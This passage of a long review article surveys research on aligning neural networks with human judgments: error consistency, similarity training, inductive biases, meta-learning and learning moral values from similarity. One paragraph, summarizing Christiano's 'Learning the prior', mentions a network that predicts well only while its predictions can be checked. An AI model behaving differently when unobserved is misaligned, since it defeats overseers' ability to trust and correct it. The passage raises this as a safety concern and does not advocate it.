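| Each of the four classifiers, on images designed to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on images designed to split two others | 64.6–72.0% |
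| 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine people | About 86% |

Much of the poor result in the first row follows from the experiment's design. The two classifiers always disagree about an image made to split them, so anyone who agrees with one must disagree with the other, and the four scores have to average about 50%. One classifier could still have stood out. In simulations where people chose according to one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images. With real people, none of the four stood out, even on images that all ten people classified the same way.

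The 17 other classifiers are better evidence of a general gap, because they were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of the 17 were closer to people. But these images divide robust classifiers, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

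This is probably because adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer stable when a real photograph changes slightly, here by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. It doesn't teach the network where to put the boundaries between categories beyond that range. So even if human labels made a network more robust to attack, it might still divide lions from dogs in places where people would not.

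### How fitting can make the wrong model look best

Odd-one-out scores have a different weakness, because researchers often fit a linear transform of a network's representation to people's choices before comparing the two. Suppose two networks both encode whether something is an animal, but this feature dominates one representation and is weak in the other. Before the transform, only the first network groups animals together as people do. The transform can strengthen the feature in the second network, and the two may then predict people's choices equally well.

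Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They fitted 20 networks to about 4.5 million human choices from THINGS, then used each fitted network in turn to generate artificial choices with as much random variation as people show. They fitted all 20 original networks to these artificial choices and checked which one best predicted choices about new images. Because they knew which network had generated the choices, they could tell whether the test identified it correctly.

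When the networks were fitted to 4.2 million artificial choices, the network that generated them fit best less than 80% of the time. With 100,000 choices, which is still a large experiment, it fit best less than half the time. The mistakes were systematic, and a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 often fit best on data that other networks had generated. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help.

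Leaving out the transform makes the right network easier to identify, but the networks then predict real people's choices much less accurately. A high score after fitting shows only that a network contains the information needed to imitate people's choices, not that it had organized that information as people do or will use it when classifying a new image. Avitan and Golan recommend testing on images from outside the training distribution, or on ones chosen to make the candidate models disagree. Error consistency doesn't need the transform, because it compares only the final answers.

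### Direct tests of training on human answers

In *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) made an early attempt to train networks to make more reasonable mistakes. For one of their methods, they asked 50 people how reasonable it would be to confuse each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and built the answers into the loss. They report more reasonable errors on both ordinary and shifted images. But calling a dog a cat counts as reasonable on their scale even if everyone can see that the picture shows a dog, so the result doesn't show that the network and people fail on the same images.

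In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained 13 classifiers on the error-prone CIFAR-10 labels that Wei and colleagues had collected. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another and different mistakes from people, even when trained on different annotators' labels. This is weak evidence against training on human uncertainty, because most of the training methods were designed to ignore annotators' errors, and the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones.

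The most direct test so far is in Hou's *HumanDec* (2026), also from November. Hou fine-tuned four small vision-language models on model-vs-human images, with either the distribution of people's choices or the correct answers as labels. Each model was trained three times with blurred images held out, three times with noisy images and three times with sketches, which gives 36 comparisons on unfamiliar kinds of image. The table counts how many clearly favored each kind of label.

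| Measure on held-out distortions | Human choices better | Unclear | Correct labels better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy against human choices | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Error consistency | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 17 | 19 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 12 | 22 |

So training on people's choices can make a model's errors more human-like on distortions that were not in its training data. This training also tended to lower accuracy. The 36 comparisons share models, images and people, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 separate experiments.

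For two of the models, Hou also replaced each image's human choices with those for another image with the same class, distortion and number of responses. This is close to the within-class shuffle missing from the CIFAR-10H studies. The original choices gave better cross-entropy than the shuffled ones in all 18 comparisons, and better than class averages in 17. The models had therefore learned something about particular images, in addition to which classes people generally confuse.

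Much of this advantage disappeared in a second experiment, ImageNet16H, which used the same 16 categories with different images, people and procedures. Training on correct labels gave better cross-entropy against human choices in 27 to 29 of 36 comparisons, depending on the rule for stopping training, and training on human choices was never clearly better. Class averages beat image-specific choices in all 18 comparisons. But when a person misidentified an image, models trained on human choices still gave the same wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than those trained on correct labels.

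*Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025) reports a similarly discouraging result. Models fine-tuned on intuitive physics and causal reasoning tasks, including on people's judgments, did not reliably generalize in a human-like way to pictures with a different appearance or to other kinds of task.

Hou's comparison used correct labels instead of majority labels, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on human choices learns from the spread of answers or only from the most common one. People were wrong about 35% of the time on the training images, so the most common answer must sometimes have been a mistake, and a model could learn to make human-like errors from those mistakes alone. The experiment also left the part of each model that processes images unchanged, so it provides little evidence about networks that learn to process images from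 human labels.

### The experiment that is still missing

Nobody appears to have published an error-consistency test on shifted images that compares networks trained on majority labels with networks trained on human label distributions. There also appears to be no such test of networks trained on similarity judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether AligNet networks choose the same odd one out as people and whether they are more accurate on shifted images, but not whether they misclassify the same images as people.

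A basic experiment would be to train the same architecture on the same photographs, once with majority labels and once with the full distributions of human labels, using several random seeds for each. People and networks would then classify the same shifted images. These images should cover both the near and far regimes of human difficulty, and several people should classify each one to measure how much people agree with one another.

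The researchers should train a third group of networks on human votes shuffled within each class, to check whether each photograph's own votes matter. They should train a fourth group on majority labels and test it on blurred images, since blur alone may do as well as human votes. They should also compare networks at similar accuracy, because the highest possible error consistency depends on accuracy.

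For similarity judgments, researchers could use existing networks. They would fit the same simple classifier, using the same labels, to an original network, a copy trained by AligNet's human-aligned teacher, and a copy trained by the unaligned teacher. If only the human-aligned copy made more human-like errors than the original, the human judgments would explain the difference.

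## Does matching human judgments make a model learn as people do afterwards?

Every comparison so far has tested a finished model against people's judgments at one moment. But developers often keep training a model, and people change their minds when they learn something new. A model that agrees with people now may respond quite differently to new evidence, so matching how people revise their judgments is a separate goal.

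### Why similarity should matter for the next example

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method that predicts a score for a new case from its similarity to cases with known scores. If there is one known case, every case has a variance of 1 and the scores contain no noise, the prediction is very simple:

prediction = s × y

Here y is the known score and s is the similarity between the known case and the new one.

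Suppose two learners score animals from 1 (safe) to −1 (dangerous) and start by predicting 0 for every animal. They then find out that one animal is dangerous. Learner A thinks a new animal is 0.9 similar to it, and learner B thinks it is 0.2 similar. Later they find out that a second animal, unrelated to the first, is safe. Both think the new animal is 0.4 similar to the safe animal, which adds 0.4 to each prediction.

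| Evidence so far | Learner A's prediction | Learner B's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First animal scored −1 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Second animal scored 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The learners made identical predictions at the start and both fit the two known animals exactly, but they end up with predictions on opposite sides of zero. The similarities each learner uses act as an inductive bias, which had no effect on predictions until the learners saw evidence.

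Soft labels constrain a network's outputs only on the labelled inputs, so they can't distinguish these two learners. Similarity judgments can, because they indicate whether the new animal's similarity to the dangerous one is 0.9 or 0.2. This is the main reason to expect representational alignment to affect how a model generalizes from what it learns next, as well as its current answers. The mathematics also applies exactly when developers freeze a network's representation and fit a linear predictor to it with a Gaussian prior on the predictor's weights, because the result is a Gaussian process that uses dot products as similarities.

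However, odd-one-out choices leave part of this bias undetermined. Suppose the similarities in a triplet are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for a person, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for a network. Both sets give the same choice probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities. But after learning that one animal in the closest pair is dangerous, a person who reasoned like a Gaussian process would score the other −0.9, and the network would score it −0.6. The network would generalize too cautiously even though it ranks the similarities in the same order as the person.

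### What happens when the whole network trains

The argument is weaker when developers train more than the last layer. The effect of a correction on other images depends on J(x′)J(x)ᵀ, the product of derivatives introduced earlier. This product reduces to the dot product of the two images' representations when only the last layer trains. Training every layer adds terms from the earlier layers, but similarity training has supervised only the final representation.

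The representation also changes during later training. Two animals with a similarity of 0.9 after alignment may have a similarity of 0.5 after training on an unrelated task. AligNet's weight penalty limited such changes during alignment, but it doesn't apply in later training unless developers add it again.

Even if the representation does not change, other parts of the learning process still differ from a person's. A Gaussian process makes the same predictions regardless of the order of the evidence, while a network's final weights depend on the optimizer, the architecture and the order of the data. Developers also usually shuffle the examples and repeat them many times, whereas people experience most events once.

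Nobody appears to have measured how the similarities in a human-aligned network change under further training, or whether its later generalizations still resemble people's.

### People and networks learning the same categories

The closest existing test kept the representations frozen. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked 91 people to give each pictured object to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes. The correct choice depended on a hidden property, such as how metallic the object was. Each person saw 120 different pictures and got feedback after every choice. In a second task, 82 people repeatedly chose the more rewarding of two pictures.

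The researchers then simulated each person's learning with 86 networks. Before each trial, they fitted a linear model to a network's representations of the pictures the person had already seen, and used it to predict the person's next choice. Versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the reward task.

Three sets of networks in the study had already been trained to be more human-like, but none consistently predicted people's choices better than its unaligned baselines. One set used gLocal, and another used Harmonization, which trains networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. Both improved accuracy on the learning tasks on average, but neither reliably made the networks learn more like people.

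The conditions favored the simple argument, so this is fairly strong evidence against it. The representations couldn't drift, and the learner in the reward task was Bayesian linear regression, which is a Gaussian process. The hidden properties also came from a model of people's similarity judgments on THINGS, the same source gLocal trains on. One possible explanation is that people don't learn like a linear model, in which case even a representation that matched people's perfectly could produce a sequence of choices unlike theirs.

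### Training a network on learning itself

Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) used it without any human judgments in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*. They made a task from each of 7,251 visual concepts inside CLIP, such as "small animals" or "fabric items". In each task, a small network saw up to 120 images in sequence, along with the correct answer for each previous image, and had to work out which concept the task used.

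The images reached this network through a frozen image encoder and a trainable linear transform. After training, the researchers kept only the transform and compared the transformed representations with the originals for each of four encoders.

| Test against people | Encoders for which meta-learning gave a better fit |
| --- | --- |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices | 4 of 4 |
| Learning categories (the dinosaur task) | 4 of 4 |
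| Learning rewards | 2 of 4, with no clear difference for the others |

A control network trained on the same concepts but had a separate output for each one, so it never had to infer the current task. It fit people less well in most comparisons. Practice at learning therefore seems to have improved the fit beyond what exposure to the concepts alone achieved.

Meta-learning on tasks based on lower-level features such as textures, or on CLIP's raw internal numbers, generally matched people's behavior less well. Those versions had only 499 and 768 training tasks, so having fewer tasks may explain some of the difference.

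The two studies suggest that a representation built for fast learning may predict human learning better than one fitted to human similarity judgments, but the comparison is rough because they used different networks. In the 2026 study, Demircan and colleagues also discarded the part of the network that had learned how to learn and again put a standard linear learner on top of the representations, so they didn't test whether the meta-trained network itself revises its guesses as people do.

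### Language and programs as sources of human bias

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested a network that did have to revise its guesses. It started with a four-by-four grid with one red tile uncovered, and had to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. Each tile it uncovered gave it evidence about the hidden pattern.

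To find out which patterns people expect, the researchers showed someone a grid with one tile covered and asked what color the tile should be if a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next person got the completed grid with a different tile covered. Over many repetitions, grids appear in proportion to how natural people find them. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network to make the same single-tile guesses with over 99% accuracy. They then used it to generate a second set of grids with similar statistics.

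People did better on the grids that people had produced, but the network trained for the search task did better on the machine-made ones. Training it only on grids that came from people had not been enough to give it a human bias.

The researchers then trained the network to also predict a vector that summarized a description of the hidden grid. They tried several kinds of description.

| Extra training target | Where the network did better |
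| --- | --- |
| None | Machine-made grids |
| The grid itself | No significant difference |
| Template text listing each red tile | Machine-made grids |
| Descriptions written by people | Human grids |
| Programs built from basic moves | No significant difference |
| Programs that could reuse learned subroutines | Human grids |

People wrote descriptions such as "U shape", and the learned subroutines captured similar patterns. Both are shorter than a list of tiles, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias transfers because of this abstraction. Human descriptions also made the network worse than the baseline on machine-made grids, so it had not simply become better at the game.

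This is more direct evidence about inductive bias than a match on odd-one-out choices. But "human-like" here only means doing better on one set of grids than on the other. Two players could show the same gap in performance while uncovering tiles in different orders, and the study didn't compare individual moves.

### Putting a prior into the starting weights

A Bayesian prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any evidence arrives, so it is an explicit inductive bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer such a prior into a network. Their prior covered formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". It gave higher probability to languages with short definitions.

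The researchers drew a language from the prior, trained a temporary copy of the network on some of its strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a future copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds of this, the network learned 56 test languages about as efficiently as a Bayesian program did. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples.

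The transferred bias depended on the prior. When the researchers removed repetition from the prior's building blocks, the network got worse at languages that need repetition. On English, the effects were smaller and harder to predict. After training on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children, the network had a perplexity of 19.66 (lower is better), compared with 19.75 for an ordinary network. It handled deeply nested phrases better on most tests. It also made more use of repeated sentences, as expected, but it still did so when the researchers removed the building block that was supposed to cause this. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that the bias transfers robustly to languages like those in the meta-training, and less predictably to others.

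*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026) challenges even the first part of that conclusion. It points out that the method changes only where training starts, and that the later training still minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, with no term for the prior. In the original experiments with 10 or 100 strings, training also stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network overfitted on all 56 languages, although the effect was small where the test strings mostly repeated the training strings.

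They also tested whether the network had learned to count. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network ended strings correctly when they had up to 38 As, but failed at every larger number they tested, up to 1,000. The Bayesian program had found the rule, which works at any length. The original evaluation did not reveal the network's failure because it scored only the 25 most frequent strings.

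Counting from 16 to 38 is still generalization, so the starting weights contained something useful. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) argues that networks trained this way acquire useful mechanisms rather than a preference for simple hypotheses. In either case, the overfitting is a warning for similarity alignment, which also leaves its bias in the weights and has no term to protect that bias if someone else later trains the network. The analogy is loose, since these were small networks learning artificial languages.

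### Training on how people revise

Developers who want a model to revise its judgments as people do can train it on examples of people doing so. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, first trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model on artificial problems, then fine-tuned it on what people concluded after seeing a few examples.

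One of their four tests was the number game. A hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100, and people see a few of them and judge which others it would produce. The researchers fine-tuned the network on people's answers for 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 others.

| Model | Correlation with people's answers | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.30 |
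| Network trained only to imitate the Bayesian model | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Network trained on both | 0.81 | 0.15 |

After seeing 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favored multiples of 6. People mostly missed that rule, and the network trained on data from both learned to give much more weight to "even numbers". The human data changed how the network weighted hypotheses, and the change carried over to sets of numbers it had not trained on.

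The method also transferred between experiments. In a test where people learned to sort objects by shape, color and size, fine-tuning on data from one research group's participants gave about 88% as much improvement as fine-tuning on data from the target experiment.

This network's weights stay fixed while it learns from an episode, because the examples are part of its input. Its bias therefore can't drift as it learns, but it can learn only from as many examples as fit in the input. The network also reproduced people's improvement over six blocks of the sorting test with a correlation of 0.94, but this is weaker evidence of gradual learning than it seems. The network received a label identifying each block, so it could have learned how accurate people usually are at that stage without improving through experience.

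In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), the hypotheses are sentences, so people can in principle read the model's conclusions. The researchers fit the prior over these hypotheses directly to human judgments.

### Leaving the generalizing to people

In *Learning the prior*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) proposed a different answer to the same problem. People would decide how to generalize, and networks would be used only to imitate those decisions. He observes that a network's training procedure amounts to a strange prior, which may favor whatever is easiest for the optimizer to find. He considers this a safety problem because the network can generalize in ways that its developers would reject. In a companion post, he adds that a network might come to contain a goal-directed system that predicts well only while someone can check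 its predictions.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* illustrates this with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the training set stand on snow, but some in a new set stand on grass. The rules "huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves" and "huskies are pictures with white pixels at the bottom" fit the training photographs equally well, though a person would find the second absurd.

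The method searches for a set of written instructions, Z, that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the instructions. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that they would give the correct label y for photograph x if they believed the instructions, and the sum is over the training photographs. Suppose the sum is −100 for both rules, and people's log prior is −5 for the wolf rule and −20 for the snow rule. The wolf rule then has the higher total, −105 compared with −120.

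People then use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network trained on those labels labels the rest. The network never has to generalize from snow to grass, because its training photographs come from the same set as the ones it will label. In practice, networks would also imitate people's answers during the search, since people couldn't rate every candidate by hand.

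The main difficulty is finding a form for Z that can hold everything a network could learn from the data, remain understandable to people, and be easy to search for. A page of text might be enough for dog breeds, but probably not for protein folding. One suggestion is a neural network with notes on what each part does, but people would have to check that the notes are true. In a later comment, Christiano wrote that a competitive Z may have to "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Such a Z would be about as hard to understand as the network it was meant to replace.

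Even a good Z would not prevent rare failures. Commenters pointed out that a network could imitate people almost perfectly in training and still give a disastrous answer once in a very large number of questions. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees good answers only on average.

### Comparing changes of mind

An experiment could settle much of this by aligning a model, training it further on new data, and comparing the changes in its judgments with the changes in people's. AligNet's networks would again be convenient to start with, and the unaligned teacher's copies could serve as a control. People and networks would first judge a fixed set of test pictures, then learn an unfamiliar category from the same few examples in the same order, and then judge the test pictures again.

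The researchers should compare how much people's and the network's answers change, not only their final answers, because a network that started close to people could still look human-like at the end if neither had learned much. For each test picture, the change is the probability given to the new category after learning minus the probability before. The correlation between people's changes and a network's would show whether the same evidence affected their judgments of the same pictures. Comparing the changes in two groups of people would give the noise ceiling for that correlation.

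Some examples should contradict the rule that earlier ones suggest, since extending a rule and giving one up may depend on different biases. A person can learn a category for the first time only once, so each order of examples would need a separate group of people.

The researchers should train each network twice, once with its representation frozen and once with all its weights free to change. They should repeat the odd-one-out test afterwards to measure how much the similarities have changed. If the human-aligned copy changes its judgments as people do only when its representation is frozen, the bias is useful but doesn't survive further training. If it does no better than the other copies even with its representation frozen, people's similarity judgments probably leave out much of what guides their learning.

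## Can human-like similarity help a model learn moral judgments?

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) extends the argument that similarity guides later learning from pictures to moral judgments about actions. If someone tells an AI agent that stealing candy is wrong, the agent should also avoid acts that people regard as similar, such as stealing a pencil, without trying them first. It can do this only if it judges similarity roughly as people do. An agent that grouped actions by the objects involved might conclude that buying candy is wrong too.

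### What the theory predicts

Wynn and colleagues treat the person and the agent as two Gaussian processes with different similarities. In the simplest case, the agent knows one action's score and has to predict another's. If the person gives the two actions a similarity of t, the agent gives them s, and scores have a variance of 1, the agent's expected squared error is

(1 − t²) + (s − t)²

The first term remains even if the agent's similarities exactly match the person's, and the second grows as the two diverge. If t is 0.9, an agent that also puts the similarity at 0.9 has an error of 0.19, and one that puts it at 0.2 has an error of 0.68. Ignoring similarity and always predicting the average gives an error of 1. Overestimating similarity can do worse than ignoring it: if t is 0.3 and s is 0.9, the error is 1.27.

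An agent that knows the scores of several actions can misjudge how similar a new action is to them, or how similar they are to each other. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the first mistake does more harm. Suppose stealing candy scores −1, returning a lost wallet scores 1, and a person sees no similarity between them. The person sees stealing a pencil as 0.8 similar to stealing candy and 0.2 similar to returning the wallet, and so predicts a score of −0.6 for it. An agent that lowers the 0.8 to 0.6 predicts −0.4. An agent that instead gives the two known actions a similarity of 0.2 predicts −0.75, which is slightly closer to the person's prediction. But 25 known actions have 300 similarities among themselves and only 25 to any new action, so small mistakes about how the known actions compare could add up.

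The theory assumes that every action has one true score, that similarities stay fixed while the agent learns, and that people generalize like a Gaussian process. In the dinosaur experiment, networks aligned with human similarity judgments did not reliably learn more like people, which gives some reason to doubt the last assumption.

### Fifty actions and ten scales

The main experiment used 50 short descriptions adapted from the justice section of ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios. They describe actions such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride, and no longer bringing wine to game nights because the host is a recovering alcoholic.

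In one survey, 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100, in response to a question that did not mention morality. Each of the 1,225 pairs received more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the individual actions on ten scales, such as morality, honesty and popularity, with 20 people per scale. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings from both groups.

The agents were simple programs that predict an action's score from its similarity to actions they have already tried. Each agent used similarities from a different language model. Most of the models were embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector, but the researchers asked GPT models directly how related two actions were. They measured each model's representational alignment as the correlation between its similarities and people's. This correlation was fairly low for all 20 models listed, from 0.06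 for Doc2Vec, an early embedding method, to 0.40 for GPT-4.

Each run assigned 25 actions to learning and 25 to testing. In each phase, the agent made 1,000 choices from changing subsets of the actions and received a noisy reward centered on the average human score. Choosing an action that scored below 50 counted as a bad choice. The researchers did 100 runs per model and correlated alignment with performance.

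| Scale | Reward, learning | Bad choices, learning | Reward, testing | Bad choices, testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
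| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On nine of the ten scales, agents with more human-like similarities earned more in testing and made fewer bad choices. As the theory also predicted, test reward on these nine scales correlated more strongly with alignment measured only on pairs of one learning action and one test action than with alignment measured only on pairs of learning actions. For morality, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50.

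During learning, however, agents with more human-like similarities made more bad choices on morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions scoring just under 50 and far fewer scoring near zero, which fits their higher average reward. For morality, the relationship also reverses when alignment is measured only on the learning actions. Still, the simple count of bad choices doesn't support the claim that human-like similarity makes moral learning safer.

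The correlations also look more certain than they are, because they are calculated as if every run were a separate observation. All 100 runs of one model use the same similarities, so there are only about 20 cases, and several come from the same model families. The morality ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging them hides any disagreement.

### A control based on text length

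To check that human similarity judgments don't help with everything, the researchers invented a meaningless value, the number of characters in an action's description. They also built a second set of similarities from differences in description length. The table shows average rewards.

| What earned reward | Similarities used | Learning | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | Human | 80.0 | 71.3 |
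| Morality | Length | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Length | Human | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

In the learning phase, each kind of similarity worked best for its own task. In testing, human similarities worked better on both tasks, even though the length similarities came directly from the quantity the agent had to predict. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky divisions of the actions into learning and test sets. The control therefore shows that human similarities are not always best during learning, but its test results are unclear. On the morality task, though, agents made about 18 bad choices in testing with human similarities and 438 with length similarities.

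### Is the answer already in the similarities?

If people call two actions similar because both are wrong, their similarity judgments already contain moral judgments, so it is unsurprising that the similarity judgments help an agent learn morality.

The study's simulations built moral information into the similarities. Each imaginary action had a moral score from −3 to 3, and the similarity of two actions was 6 minus the difference between their scores. If one action is known to score −3, its similarities to the other actions reveal all their scores. An action with a similarity of 1 to it, for instance, must score 2. Wynn and colleagues then corrupted the similarities by different amounts. Across three kinds of agent, alignment with the original similarities had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.75 with reward and −0.70 to −0.80 with immoral choices. With badly corrupted similarities, agents did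 worse than a baseline that ignored similarity, as the theory would suggest. These results confirm that the agents use good similarities, but they provide no evidence about human morality.

The human data are better because different people gave the two kinds of rating and the similarity question was general. But someone who rates stealing a quarter as similar to refusing to pay for a taxi probably sees both as theft. Wynn and colleagues reply that representations need not be "directly correlated" with the values an agent learns, and note that one set of similarities helped on a range of scales.

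That reply is only partly convincing, because the scales probably overlap. People who find an action dishonest will often also find it unfair, disloyal and bad for someone's popularity. If a general sense of good and bad affects both the similarity ratings and most of the scales, nine successes are much weaker evidence than they seem. Difficulty and enjoyability, the two scales with the weakest test results, are also among the least related to right and wrong.

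One result does support the paper, though. When an agent used people's own similarity judgments instead of a language model's, it scored 66.2 in testing on difficulty, compared with 42.6 when it used length similarities. People's ratings therefore seem to contain more than a judgment of good and bad. The paper attributes the failure on difficulty to people differing so much in what they find hard that their ratings don't reflect a shared representation. This result also casts doubt on that explanation.

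The ratings already collected would allow a more direct test. Researchers could predict each pair's similarity from the difference between its two moral scores, subtract that prediction, and give the agent only the remainder. If the remainder still helped the agent learn moral judgments, the similarity ratings would contain useful information beyond the moral scores.

Even if the answer is partly in the input, the method could be useful, but only if a model can extend similarity judgments to actions that nobody has rated. It doesn't save human effort on a fixed list of actions. The similarity survey took 28,000 ratings, while asking 20 people to score all 50 actions for morality took 1,000.

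### Changing the similarities on purpose

Like the surveys of vision models, these correlations can't show what would happen if a developer made one model more human-like. Wynn and colleagues tested this in a limited way by blending each language model's similarities with people's, and every model performed better as the human share increased. But the blend includes people's ratings of the test actions, which a trained model would have to infer.

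In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a representation on human similarity judgments and then used it to learn what people want, though for robot movement rather than morality. To give the similarity judgments, people picked the odd one out of three movements of a robot arm. The researchers then taught the robot individual preferences, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop, by asking which of two movements someone preferred.

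In simulations, a representation learned from enough similarity answers predicted new preferences better than one learned without human input or one learned from other preferences. In a study where ten people each gave 100 similarity answers, it beat a random representation, even for people whose answers it had not used. The effect was much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues had told participants which two features of the movements mattered, and some struggled to weigh one against the other. Their similarity answers may therefore have contained some of their preferences, which is the same difficulty as with the moral ratings.

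### Current language models

Chat models have already learned that stealing is wrong, so they may gain little from human-like similarity on a task this simple. Wynn and colleagues tested nine chat models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, by having them choose actions directly after reading a list of earlier actions and rewards. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice. The correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.10.

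*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training a model on one value affects the others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four models from the Olmo-3 and Qwen-3 families on 49 values, one at a time, and tested each result on 66 values, all taken from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They measured spillover as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed. If a model acted on honesty in 60% of conflicts before being trained on fairness and 80% afterwards, the spillover would be 0.5.

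They then asked whether the similarity of two values inside the original model predicted the spillover between them. To represent a value, one of their methods averages the model's internal activity on responses that support it and subtracts the average for responses that oppose it. Similarity measured by the best methods based on internal activity had a correlation of 0.45 with spillover, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. Any measure that gives a pair of values the same score in both directions could reach a correlation of at most 0.89.

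This is good evidence that similarity matters for value learning in recent language models. However, Liu and colleagues used the models' own similarities, and a model could generalize very predictably in ways that people would find strange. The result therefore doesn't show that human-like similarities would improve value learning.

It is also unclear how human-like these models' moral similarities are. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models, including GPT-5.2, rank the same 140 moral statements. The models' distances between statements had a correlation of at most 0.18 with people's, and newer models were not consistently closer. But the human distances came from differences among three common viewpoints, while each model's came from differences among ten repeated rankings by that model. If a model's rankings differ mostly at random, a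 low correlation is weak evidence about how it organizes values.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that small open models internally represent six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, as distinct but related. It found no sign of the division moral psychology predicts between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups together. But the test was too weak to show whether the division exists, because six concerns can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so no result could have reached the usual 5% significance level.

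### Shared concepts before shared values

Similarity between actions is not enough if the model misunderstands what someone was trying to do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is open will conclude that she prefers fast food.

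Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior, usually makes this assumption. Rane and colleagues instead infer the person's rewards R and their picture of the world T̃ together from the observed path ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

They also give an upper limit on how much worse an agent can do if it ignores the person's picture of the world. The limit is proportional to the largest reward, to the mismatch between the two pictures, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. That last factor is 90 if γ is 0.9 and 9,900 if γ is 0.99. Misunderstandings can therefore greatly reduce an agent's performance in long-term planning, although the actual loss may be far below the limit.

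The researchers tested this in small mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers didn't notice. In the hardest case, the walker reached their preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, but the joint method and 70 of 100 human participants inferred the right one. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, though across only four scenarios. The researchers also gave the joint method exact information about what the walker might have overlooked, which it would lack in real life.

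In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. For example, an agent with no concept of a recovering alcoholic might see the guest in the ETHICS experiment who stops bringing wine as similar to people who refuse favors out of spite. But this requirement seems too strong as a general claim about representations. In an early version of their experiment, Wynn and colleagues found that similarities from GPT-3.5 worked well despite an alignment of only 0.15.

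### Values that follow from other values

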